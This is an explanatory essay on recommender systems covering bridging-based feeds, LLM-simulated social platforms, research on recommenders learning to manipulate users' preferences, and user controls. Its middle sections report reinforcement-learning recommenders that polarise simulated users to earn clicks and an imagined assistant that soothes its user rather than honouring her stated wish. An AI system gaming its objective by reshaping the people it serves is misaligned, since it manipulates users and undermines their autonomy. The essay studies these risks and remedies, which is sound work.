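An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. On average, participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale, and the new feeds narrowed this gap by 1.5 points. That change is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but there is a significant effect on the wider index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends in each party.

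About half of the improvement came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party rather than more warmly towards the other. The result therefore differs from Piccardi's more than it appears to, because his two-point gain on X came entirely from people feeling more warmly towards opponents.

Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even the feed that added news didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

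### Was it the bridging?

Only two feeds individually had significant effects on polarisation, and neither isolated the effect of bridging. One, Add News, supplied reliable journalism whether or not both sides liked it. The other combined bridging with demoting toxic posts, and the version without demotion had no clear effect.

Diverse Approval came closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's idea and had the smallest effect of all. But it used predictions from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, instead of real approval from either party. The model rated how much each side would value a post on a scale of 1 to 5, and a post needed at least 3 for both. Nobody systematically checked these predictions against real Republicans and Democrats, so the feed may have failed because the predictions were poor.

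The differences between the five feeds are too small to tell from chance, so the feeds can't be ranked by these numbers. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team had planned to include enough people to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations in each feed, more than twice the largest effect it found.

### What the new feeds did to time and enjoyment

Overall, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site's desktop version, so these small changes come to roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on both Reddit and X. The researchers conclude that a less polarising feed need not conflict with a company's business. That may be true of X, but a 7% loss would be large enough for Facebook's managers to notice.

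Even the result for X is uncertain. Time spent there rose with four of the five feeds but fell by half a minute with Diverse Approval, and the simple average across all five is a rise of only 0.13 minutes. The reported overall figure of 0.32 minutes matches the figure for the two feeds built on bridging classifiers, so it may mostly describe those two.

People also reported slightly worse experiences, such as fewer meaningful connections or more posts that they thought were bad for the world, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the team hadn't tested the feeds on users first, or because more news about the other party is "kind of a downer". Both feeds also added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The feed that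 demoted toxic posts reduced polarisation without clearly worsening people's experience, which makes it the more attractive of the two that worked.

### Would a whole platform do better?

Stray and his co-authors argue that a platform would get larger effects than they did, for three reasons. They couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. If everyone's feed changed, people who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with their friends. And politicians, journalists and other creators would write differently if the ranking rewarded different things.

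The point about phones is the strongest. Participants averaged under nine minutes a day on the desktop versions of the three sites, but about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total, so most of what they saw was unchanged. But if effects grow in proportion to exposure, even tripling the exposure would produce an effect of only 0.08 standard deviations, which would narrow a 40-point gap by only about 4.5 points. That would still be worthwhile, particularly because an algorithm can keep running, whereas the effects of one-off exercises tend to fade.

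The experiment described earlier gives the argument about friends some support, because people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer. Creators are harder to predict. They respond to rankings, as publishers on Facebook did, but not always as designers hope. A senator might start writing fairly about her opponents, or she might post more uncontroversial material, such as pictures of her dog.

Since no platform-wide experiment exists, some researchers have built artificial platforms. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 simulated users, each run by a language model with a persona drawn from a survey of American voters. The users could write posts, repost and follow each other. They soon formed partisan clusters, and 10% of the posts received 90% of the reposts, even though the platform had no elaborate recommender.

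The researchers then tried six remedies in deliberately extreme forms. One promoted posts that classifiers rated highly for empathy and reasoning, much like the Uprank Bridging feed. It increased the share of cross-party links more than any other remedy, but only from about 8% to 13%. On the researchers' index of who follows whom, where −1 means that people follow only their own side and 0 means an even mix, this was a change from −0.84 to −0.74. The remedy also weakened the slight advantage that more partisan users had in winning followers and reposts, but it concentrated attention even more on a few high-scoring posts.

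The other remedies did less or had worse side effects. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme users. Showing people more posts from the other party changed very little because they kept engaging with their own side.

These results are evidence against the hope that small effects on individuals will multiply once everyone's feed changes, because everyone's feed changed in the simulation. But they don't refute it, since Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed and reposted whom, not how anyone felt about the other party, and the simulated users had no careers that depended on getting attention. The researchers present the results as a starting point and warn that such models are hard to check against reality.

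Simulations may predict the direction of a change's effect on people, but not its size. In another simulation, described in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed 40-post feeds to nearly 14,000 simulated users. Adding news made them engage with it more, as it had in a study of real people. But moving the same two news posts to first and third place increased engagement with news sevenfold, while position mattered far less to the real Reddit users in the experiment described earlier.

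### Minorities, and conflicts worth having

If the effects were larger, it would matter more who decides what counts as bridging. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers decided, and some of their choices were debatable. Challenging Stereotypes screened out strongly partisan or excessively pessimistic posts, using cut-offs that team members set by looking at examples. An accurate warning about a disaster might well sound pessimistic. The team also dropped a classifier for "nuance" after finding that it mostly measured comment length.

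The choice of groups matters more than any cut-off. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Suppose a religious minority makes up 4% of users, and 60% of each political camp enjoy a post that mocks it. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.36, as high as item Y in the earlier example. If the platform treats the minority as a third group and none of its members approve, the product is zero and the post drops in the ranking.

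Recognising more groups creates a problem, because each group can block posts the others like. If a small band of extremists counted as a group, they could bury a post condemning their latest attack, even if everyone else on the platform approved of the post. A platform can avoid this by refusing to treat extremists as a group, but then it has to judge who is extreme, which is the kind of judgement bridging was meant to avoid.

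Bridging also gives a minority more power to stop posts than to promote them. In the network of 100 people, a post liked by 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority scores 0.09, the same as item X. Average approval would also rank it low, at 26%, so bridging is no worse for the minority here. But neither method ensures that anybody hears what the minority most wants to say.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) makes this criticism of bridging in online consultations and develops an alternative that guarantees proportional representation. Roughly, if a fifth of participants share a view, about two of every ten selected statements should be ones they support. A feed could reserve some places for posts that matter to smaller groups and fill the rest by bridging.

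A harder objection is that some conflicts are justified. In a country that denies part of its population the vote, a post asking everybody to stay calm may win approval on both sides, while a post demanding the vote may win approval mainly from the people who lack it. A bridging feed would favour the call for calm, and so help to keep things as they are. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that conflict can drive social change and that some divides perhaps shouldn't be bridged. They also mention an intervention that made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of political violence. A platform that measured only hostility would have judged it a success.

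They reply that people can approve of a post without agreeing with it. A conservative might value a liberal's honest account of an abortion and still want the law changed. This works better when the platform asks whether something is helpful, as Community Notes does, than when it counts likes, which people often use to show agreement. Ranking by engagement, which bridging would replace, may spread an angry demand for the vote, but it may equally spread the angriest replies.

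A platform could limit the damage by making bridging only one of several terms in the ranking score, and by leaving it out where accuracy matters more than agreement, such as advice during an epidemic. It would also have to watch for cheating, since accounts that pose as the other side could fake cross-party approval. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that colluding groups could exploit Community Notes.

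Ovadya and Thorburn would ideally let the people affected decide how much bridging they want. Because billions of users can't all deliberate together, they suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a representative random sample of people studies a question and discusses it with help from trained facilitators. An assembly could decide, for example, whether a religious minority should count as a group of its own, which rating data can't settle. But platforms can change their ranking weights within months, so an assembly that met once a year would do better to set limits on the ranking than to choose the weights.

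## Stopping the system from learning to change its users

Bridging, quality scores and survey answers change what a platform rewards, but a system could still earn the reward by changing people's tastes instead of serving them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* that algorithms built to maximise clicks do this, making people more predictable. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called this a bold and surprising claim and asked for evidence. Researchers have shown in simulations that this can happen, but they know far less about real platforms.

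### How far ahead the system looks

A recommender trained only to get the next click is not rewarded for a click that its recommendation leads to next week. With reinforcement learning, later clicks can count too, because the system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect the most reward over many steps. The number of steps it takes into account is called its horizon.

Suppose a left-leaning man clicks on 40% of the left-wing posts he sees and 10% of the right-wing ones. Right-wing posts annoy him, and each one multiplies his chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by 1.1. Over 30 recommendations, a feed of only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If the system shows him six right-wing posts first, those six get only 0.6 clicks, but his click rate on left-wing posts rises to 71%. The other 24 recommendations then get 17 clicks, for a total of 17.6.

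If the system plans over eight or fewer recommendations, annoying him never increases its total clicks, because too few left-wing posts remain to make up for the clicks it loses. A system trained only on the next click would not benefit from showing him a right-wing post.

Shortening a system's horizon removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but it can also make the system ignore the later harm from tricks that work immediately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system with a horizon of one step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

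### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A system may also optimize over a longer horizon than its engineers intended. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the data they later have to predict. A news recommender could raise its accuracy by changing what its readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The researchers asked which training methods would let a system learn to do this.

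They built a simple game in which the system chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point. A system that ignores future rewards should always defect, and the system nearly always did under ordinary training.

The researchers then added an outer loop, in which they trained many copies of the system at once and periodically replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but many ended up cooperating. Copies that had cooperated earlier tended to have better scores at selection time, so the outer loop tended to keep and duplicate them.

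Q-learning, a common method, was set to ignore future rewards but still failed in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. The system tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it often also received the reward for having cooperated one step earlier. Q-learning then attributed that reward to the current action.

Platforms do something similar to the outer loop by hand when they train each version of a ranking system on immediate clicks but keep the one with the best retention. In principle, this could favour a version that changes its users, even though nobody intended this. The effect is probably much weaker than in the game, because a company compares a few versions designed by people rather than copying versions automatically over many generations.

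Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and that users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Under these assumptions, users' interests would have shifted somewhat with any recommender, but training with the outer loop made them shift faster and further. It also made the system accurate sooner.

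One remedy, context swapping, moves each copy of the system to a different group of users at every step, so that no copy benefits from changes it has caused. It worked well in a simple game but failed in a news simulation.

### A recommender that polarises simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) showed what a learned strategy for changing people might look like in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their test for "user tampering" is whether a system's recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect people's tastes.

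In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 posts to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. As with the man in the earlier example, posts from the other side make users favour their own side more strongly. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media hardened some people's opinions.

The system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on these. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but used neither approach with centrists because it had no way to polarise them. The same pattern appeared with simulated users who were not part of its training.

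A much simpler policy, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one did nearly as well. But the result also suggests that a platform might lose little by ruling out the polarising strategy.

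The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use a way of changing people if one exists. It can't show that real people react so reliably, and the researchers say their model is highly simplified.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

A platform would ideally find out how a new ranking will change people before they use it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a procedure for this:

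1. Train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates each person's tastes at each moment, looking for tastes that would explain the choices.
2. Use it to simulate how those tastes would move under the new policy, meaning the new rule for choosing items.
3. Simulate the same people under a baseline that the designers consider safe.
4. Measure the distance between the two results and subtract it from the policy's score.

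In its simplest form, the new objective is:

score = engagement − λ × shift

λ is the price the platform puts on changing people. Suppose policy A earns 10 points of engagement with a shift of 4, and policy B earns 9 with a shift of 1.

| λ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 1/3 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

B gives up one point of engagement to avoid three points of shift, so it wins once λ exceeds one third.

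To measure the shift, Carroll and his co-authors value the items people chose in two ways, by the tastes they have now and by the tastes they would have had under the baseline. Policy A's items are worth 10 to its users as they are, but would be worth only 6 to the people they would otherwise have been, which gives a shift of 4. Substituting this into the formula gives:

score = (1 − λ) × value by present tastes + λ × value by baseline tastes

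The penalty therefore pushes the system to recommend items that suit both the user as she is now and the user as she would have been without the system's influence. If she would have enjoyed an item anyway, recommending it incurs no penalty, however much her other tastes have changed.

The researchers used two baselines: the person's tastes at the start, and the tastes she would develop if she saw random items. They used random items as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They tested the method on simulated users who behaved more predictably, and so produced more engagement, if they had certain tastes. The table gives the main results. The long-horizon systems in it were trained by reinforcement learning.

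| System | Value by present tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by changing people's tastes so much that their earlier selves would have slightly disliked the items it recommended. The next-step system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept people much closer to both baselines.

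The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon system, a loss few companies would accept. It was 7.5% lower than with the next-step system, so a platform that hasn't yet adopted long-horizon training would lose less.

The penalised system was bound to do better on measures that formed part of its training. The method also worked when the system had to rely on estimated tastes, which was a more useful test. A system trained on the estimates performed almost as well when the researchers judged it by the simulated users' true tastes.

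However, the estimates made the harmful system look better than it was. Its recommendations had an estimated value of 1.28 when judged by users' starting tastes and 2.05 when judged by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, but both true values were negative. The harmful system still scored below the penalised one, so the estimates would have helped a company choose between the two. But a company that approved any system with a positive estimated value would have approved the harmful one.

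Real tastes are also harder to estimate than simulated ones, because a platform sees only choices and has to assume how tastes produce them. If the assumption is wrong, the platform may mistake boredom for a new interest. Older recommenders may also have partly shaped a long-standing user's present tastes, which would make those tastes a poor starting point. Carroll and his co-authors therefore developed a second model that estimates a person's original tastes from her later choices.

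### Removing the reward for changing people

A penalty for changing people gives the system an incentive to keep them as they are. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try instead to remove the incentive to influence whether people change. During training, they calculate the reward for a recommendation as though the person's tastes had followed a baseline course. The system gets no credit for extra clicks that come from changing someone's tastes, but it can still adapt if those tastes change for other reasons.

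In their example, a robot has to finish an errand before an ice cream melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary reward would teach the robot to push him in. The new method trains the robot as if he will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way round. But if he falls in by accident, the robot will use the short path.

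Farquhar and his co-authors tested three ways of setting the baseline for tastes: simulating a policy they trusted, using a rule of thumb about how tastes usually move, and holding tastes fixed. In Krueger's news simulation, all three slowed the drift in people's interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time.

None of them stopped the drift in readers' interests. Simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they kept returning to the same topics. This helps explain why context swapping failed. Swapping slowed the system's learning at first, but eventually made its predictions more accurate, and so caused more drift.

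Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental influence doesn't easily change people's tastes. Farquhar and his co-authors suggest this might be true of political views, since people already hear arguments from many directions. It may be less true of a teenager's idea of a normal body.

### Which changes are welcome?

All of these methods need a baseline for measuring changes in users' tastes, and no choice of baseline is neutral. If the platform uses a woman's original tastes, it counts her discovery of jazz as harm. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly object that if tastes are held fixed, someone who becomes interested in politics on her own would keep getting a feed designed for her old interests.

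Using a random feed as the baseline allows for changes in taste, but people without a recommender would not be seeing random posts. Changes that would have happened anyway are also not necessarily good. A lonely man might start gambling without an algorithm's influence, and a baseline that includes this change could penalise a feed that steered him away from gambling.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count when people change. Each way fails in some cases.

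| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's tastes at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Her tastes at the end | It can ignore everything she wanted earlier |
| Her tastes at the start | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| The tastes she would have had without it | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Her tastes at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
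| Her tastes at the next step only | It can still use clickbait |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide what she should want |
| Every set of tastes she might have | It may be able to do almost nothing |

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. He would rate being shown them at −100 in his original state, but rates it at +100 as a believer. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step gets a total of 0 after two steps of showing him conspiracy theories, and a positive total from the third.

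Most people would say that the system has wronged Bob. But the numbers could be the same for a man who hates the idea of opera, hears some, and comes to love it. Carroll and his co-authors point out that changing the story in an example can reverse people's judgement of it, even when the mathematics stays the same. A platform therefore can't tell from ratings alone which influence is legitimate. It would also need to know something about what changed in the person or how the change came about.

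Their own cautious proposal would let a system influence people only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as having no system at all. Guitar lessons for someone who wants to learn should pass, since she is glad of them both before and after. Bob's conspiracy theories fail. Unfortunately, a feed that helps a contented smoker to quit also fails if she objects now and would be grateful only later. The rule protects people from unwanted influence, but it also lets their worst-informed selves block changes that their better-informed selves would welcome.

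Another approach is to ask people which changes they want. Carroll and his co-authors leave such wishes out of their model, but suggest that including them could better capture personal autonomy. A platform could let a user say that she wants to lose interest in gambling, and then not penalise the system for moving her that way. The system could then help people quit habits without the company deciding which habits are bad.

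The platform's decision to ask users beforehand matters because the system can change what satisfies them. Carroll and his co-authors imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her later satisfaction, learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly but content, so a survey at the end would show a success. Language models trained on user approval raise the same problem.

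One could also judge influence by how it works. Krueger and his co-authors don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, and manipulation, as defined earlier, has to be covert and against the person's interests. This approach fits ordinary moral judgement better than measuring how far someone's tastes have moved. But a platform's logs can show that someone watched twelve videos and changed her mind without showing whether the videos gave her reasons or wore her down. In practice, it is probably best to treat a measured shift as grounds for investigation, as Carroll and his co-authors suggested in 2022.

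### Do real recommenders look far enough ahead?

The worry arguably doesn't apply to most feeds yet, because the usual ranking score has no term for how a post will affect the reader's tastes next month. A system using that score may change people by accident, but it gets little reward for giving up clicks today in order to reshape them.

Companies have trouble tracing retention to single posts, but that difficulty also protects users. If a platform can't tell which post brought a user back, its system will also have trouble learning which sequence of posts would make that user more predictable. Simulated users are much easier to learn from because they have a handful of interests and follow fixed rules.

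This protection may not last. By 2022, Carroll and his co-authors had described long-horizon training as a growing trend, with YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the work. Kasirzadeh and Evans reported that Facebook had begun to build it into its systems. Better models and more data would make slow effects easier to learn. Krueger's experiments also suggest that setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee that a system will be short-sighted.

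A limited search for work published since mid-2025 still found no test of these methods on real people or on a deployed recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents another theoretical model, but unlike the earlier simulations, it includes users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting. It cites surveys in which people report strategically choosing what to watch. If many people do this, simulations with passive users overstate the danger.

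Studies of recommenders' general effects on people can't establish whether systems learn to change their users. The evidence for filter bubbles and rabbit holes is mixed, partly because researchers define the terms differently, as Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) note in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*. Even clear evidence of a lasting change, such as the changes in whom people follow on X, would not show that a system had learned to cause it because the change helped it meet its training objective.

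A platform that already uses long-horizon training could test this by moving a random group of users to a short-horizon version for six months, then giving everyone the same feed for a few weeks and comparing what the two groups choose. If the long-horizon group had become noticeably easier to predict, and its tastes had moved towards whatever earns the most engagement, that would be the first real evidence for Russell's claim. The test would not expose anyone to a riskier system than the one they already use.

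## Giving users controls that work

A recommender can help a woman who wants to lose interest in gambling only if the platform gives her a way to say so. Besides time limits and turning off personalisation, controls range from a button that rejects one video to feeds built by third parties. Controls that let people say more usually take more effort to use. Many controls have little effect, either because the recommender gives more weight to people's behaviour or because the effect wears off. Others work quite well, but hardly anyone finds them.

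### Buttons that reject one item

When a user presses "not interested", the platform typically hides the post and records the choice in their history. The ranking model uses that record, along with the rest of the history, to predict how the user will respond to similar posts.

In August, X's ranking score gave a predicted "not interested" a weight of −43.2. Under a score like this, if rejecting one betting post raises the predicted chance that a user will reject the next from 0.1% to 0.3%, the next post loses about 0.09 points. If the model also predicts a 6% chance that she will reply, at 5 points per reply, this adds 0.30 points, so the post may well stay near the top of her feed.

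*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation, is the best-known test of such buttons. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the researchers randomly assigned people to five groups, and the button did something different in each. In one group it sent nothing to YouTube, while in the other four it sent a "dislike", "not interested" or "don't recommend channel", or removed the video from the person's watch history.

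Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos. They compared about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest. When the button sent nothing, about 2.3% of pairs were too similar. The most effective control, "don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, which would leave about 1.3%. It also reduced recommendations from the rejected channel, from 0.4% to 0.1%, although most people would expect none. DataEthics reports that 39.3% of 2,757 survey participants felt the controls had made no difference.

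According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The company has a point, since somebody who rejects one scary video may still like horror films. One volunteer rejected a list of scary film endings, and Mozilla counted a later list of scary opening scenes as a failure. But YouTube's reply doesn't explain why the company kept recommending channels that people had asked not to see.

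In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the same buttons in August 2022 with 140 scripted accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then used one control up to 40 times. The results look very different from Mozilla's.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
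|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The most likely reason is that the scripted accounts behaved consistently. They repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual and may have watched more videos like those they had rejected. The two studies also measured different things. Liu and his co-authors counted a topic's share of ten homepage recommendations. They found no significant effect on the recommendations beside a video that was already playing. Mozilla also found weaker effects there, perhaps because the current video is a strong clue to what the person will watch next.

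In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a more recent audit of TikTok, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people change their minds. They built up accounts with an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied their viewing histories to new accounts so that they could try different controls on identical "users". In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of recommendations for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each one and then pressed "not interested". The last figure was close to the level for an account with no history. Pressing the button can therefore outweigh watching the video, at least if somebody presses it every time.

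The researchers then ran 15 longer experiments in which some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 when accounts had rejected it by skipping, and in five when they had used "not interested". TikTok can't tell from viewing alone whether someone who watches betting videos again has changed her mind or is having a bad evening. If she is trying to quit, she needs her rejection to last, so the system would have to ignore some of her later behaviour.

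These figures may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app were hard to reproduce, and noted that there were no audits of Instagram.

### Topic settings and resets

A topic setting lets users adjust how much they see of a whole subject. TikTok has sliders for seeing more or less of broad categories, and Instagram has begun to let people add and remove topics for its short videos, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. To offer these settings, a platform needs a model that labels videos by topic, so that it can raise or lower the score of every video with a given label. Broad labels make the settings imprecise, because a slider for food can't separate recipes from extreme diets.

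Keyword filters are stricter because they remove any post that contains a listed word, regardless of its predicted engagement. But they miss posts that make the same point in other words. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with someone who had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to avoid politics and still saw political posts.

A reset makes the system treat a person much like a new user. It clears old inferences, including the useful ones, but doesn't stop the system from making them again. Kaplan's new accounts searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. They then watched every video TikTok recommended on that topic, which made up 38% to 45% of their next 200 recommendations. Someone who resets her feed to escape fitness videos, but can't resist watching the first few that appear, could soon be seeing many of them again.

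### Stating goals in advance

People can also state their goals before the system has any behaviour to learn from. Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019), in *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, tried this with 105 students in New York who used a podcast app for four weeks. Each student first picked up to eight topics they wanted to listen to, then subscribed to up to ten channels from a list. The list began with the most popular channels for half the students, and with the channels that best matched their topics for the rest. A channel got one point for each of its topics that the student had picked, plus another if its main topic was among them.

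Students with the matched list chose more of what they had said they wanted. The average share of their subscriptions that fitted their topics was 72% higher at sign-up and 36.5% higher during the four weeks. The share of their listening time that fitted was 24.9% higher. These are relative increases, so a 24.9% increase would raise a share of 50% to about 62%. Total listening time didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a company that counted only hours would have missed the improvement.

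Both groups stated a goal, so stating one was not enough to produce this effect. The difference came from the order of one list, which students saw once. The effect probably lasted because students' choices became subscriptions, which then filled the app's home page without further effort. Pressing "not interested" has no such lasting result. The study was small, though, and the researchers paid students a bonus for using the app at least five days a week. The study also measured whether the podcasts were on the right topics, not whether they were any good.

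The experiment also tested ordinary recommendations. For half the students in each group, the home page also included five new channels, chosen based on the tastes of similar listeners, that they hadn't subscribed to. These additions raised satisfaction among students who had started with the matched list and lowered it among those who had started with the popular one. An ordinary recommender may therefore serve people better if their first choices reflect their goals.

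Topic controls leave out much of what people care about, such as whether a post is kind or well informed. For *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a library of 78 values that people can turn up or down. They started with 145 values from six published lists, including the 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues. They dropped values that a single post can't express, such as variety, and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts.

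One browser extension collects about 70 posts from a person's For You feed on X. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 for every value the person has chosen. The extension multiplies each rating by the weight the person gave that value, from −1 to 1, and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives "wisdom" a weight of 1, "cheerful" 0.5 and "spam" −1. A very cheerful post with a little wisdom scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, while a very wise post that is also very spammy scores 2 − 2 = 0. Engagement doesn't affect the score, but X has already picked the 70 posts, largely by predicted engagement.

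In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library of 78 values to a single list. The researchers then asked 257 people to re-rank their own feeds for ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library and the rest with one list. Those with the library set weights for about half of the values on average, and 32% of them set a weight for even the least popular value. On average, they gave positive weights to cheerfulness and usefulness and a negative weight to spam. People with a single list made 84 requests for things it lacked, and the full library covered 55 of them.

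These results suggest that a short menu would leave many people without the option they want. The larger experiment recorded which values people chose, not how much they liked the posts, so the results don't show that the new feeds were better. Someone who adjusts 39 values in ten minutes may also be trying out the sliders more than expressing settled views.

### Asking in ordinary language

A typed request can express things that no slider covers, such as a wish for posts that are funny but not mean. A language model can judge whether a post fits the request, but running it on billions of posts each time would be far too slow and expensive. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) had a language model make 220,000 such judgements about films in advance, then trained a much faster model to imitate it. The faster model can search the whole pool of items, so a request can affect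 which items the system fetches as well as their final order.

The request then becomes one more weighted term in the ranking score, like a predicted survey answer. The researchers got better results by ranking all the films twice, once by engagement and once by the request, and taking a weighted average of the two positions. If film A ranks 1st for engagement and 800th for the request, while film B ranks 500th and 3rd, B moves ahead only if the request gets more than about 39% of the weight. Below that, A still comes first even though the platform has processed the user's request.

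Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, felt more in control and more satisfied with this system than with ordinary filters, and engagement didn't fall. However, people choosing a film already expect to think about what they want, unlike someone scrolling on a bus. The system also can only recommend films that exist. When the researchers asked for films with a green ogre and gave that request almost all the weight, they got two *Shrek* films followed by *Kung Fu Panda*.

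Large platforms began trying similar controls towards the end of 2025. The newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion describes two experiments. In Dear Algo, a test on Meta's Threads, people post requests such as "show me more about climate". In YouTube's Your Custom Feed, they type what they want more or less of. Elon Musk also announced that X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. The newsletter gives no figures for how many people use these features or how much difference they make.

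El Malki and his co-authors warn of "user agency theatre", meaning controls that seem to give users power but have little effect. Outsiders could check for this by copying an account, as Kaplan's team did, then typing a request into one copy and comparing the two feeds.

Some preferences are also hard to put into words. One person in the Bonsai study struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted fewer posts about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt wrong writing this down when other people had to live through the conflict. Sliders and buttons at least let people make these choices without explaining them.

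### Feeds built by someone else

Bluesky lets people replace the company's ranking altogether. When somebody opens a custom feed, the app requests a list of posts from the server of whoever built it, and shows them in that order. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze help people build feeds out of keywords, filters and other rules. Bonsai builds them from a written description instead, in four stages:

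1. A language model turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts and hashtags, and a list of things to include or limit. The person can edit all of these.
2. The program collects up to 100 posts per source from the past four days, and then looks for new ones every half hour.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the person's wishes. The program removes any post that scores 0.
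4. The program orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions that the person chooses.

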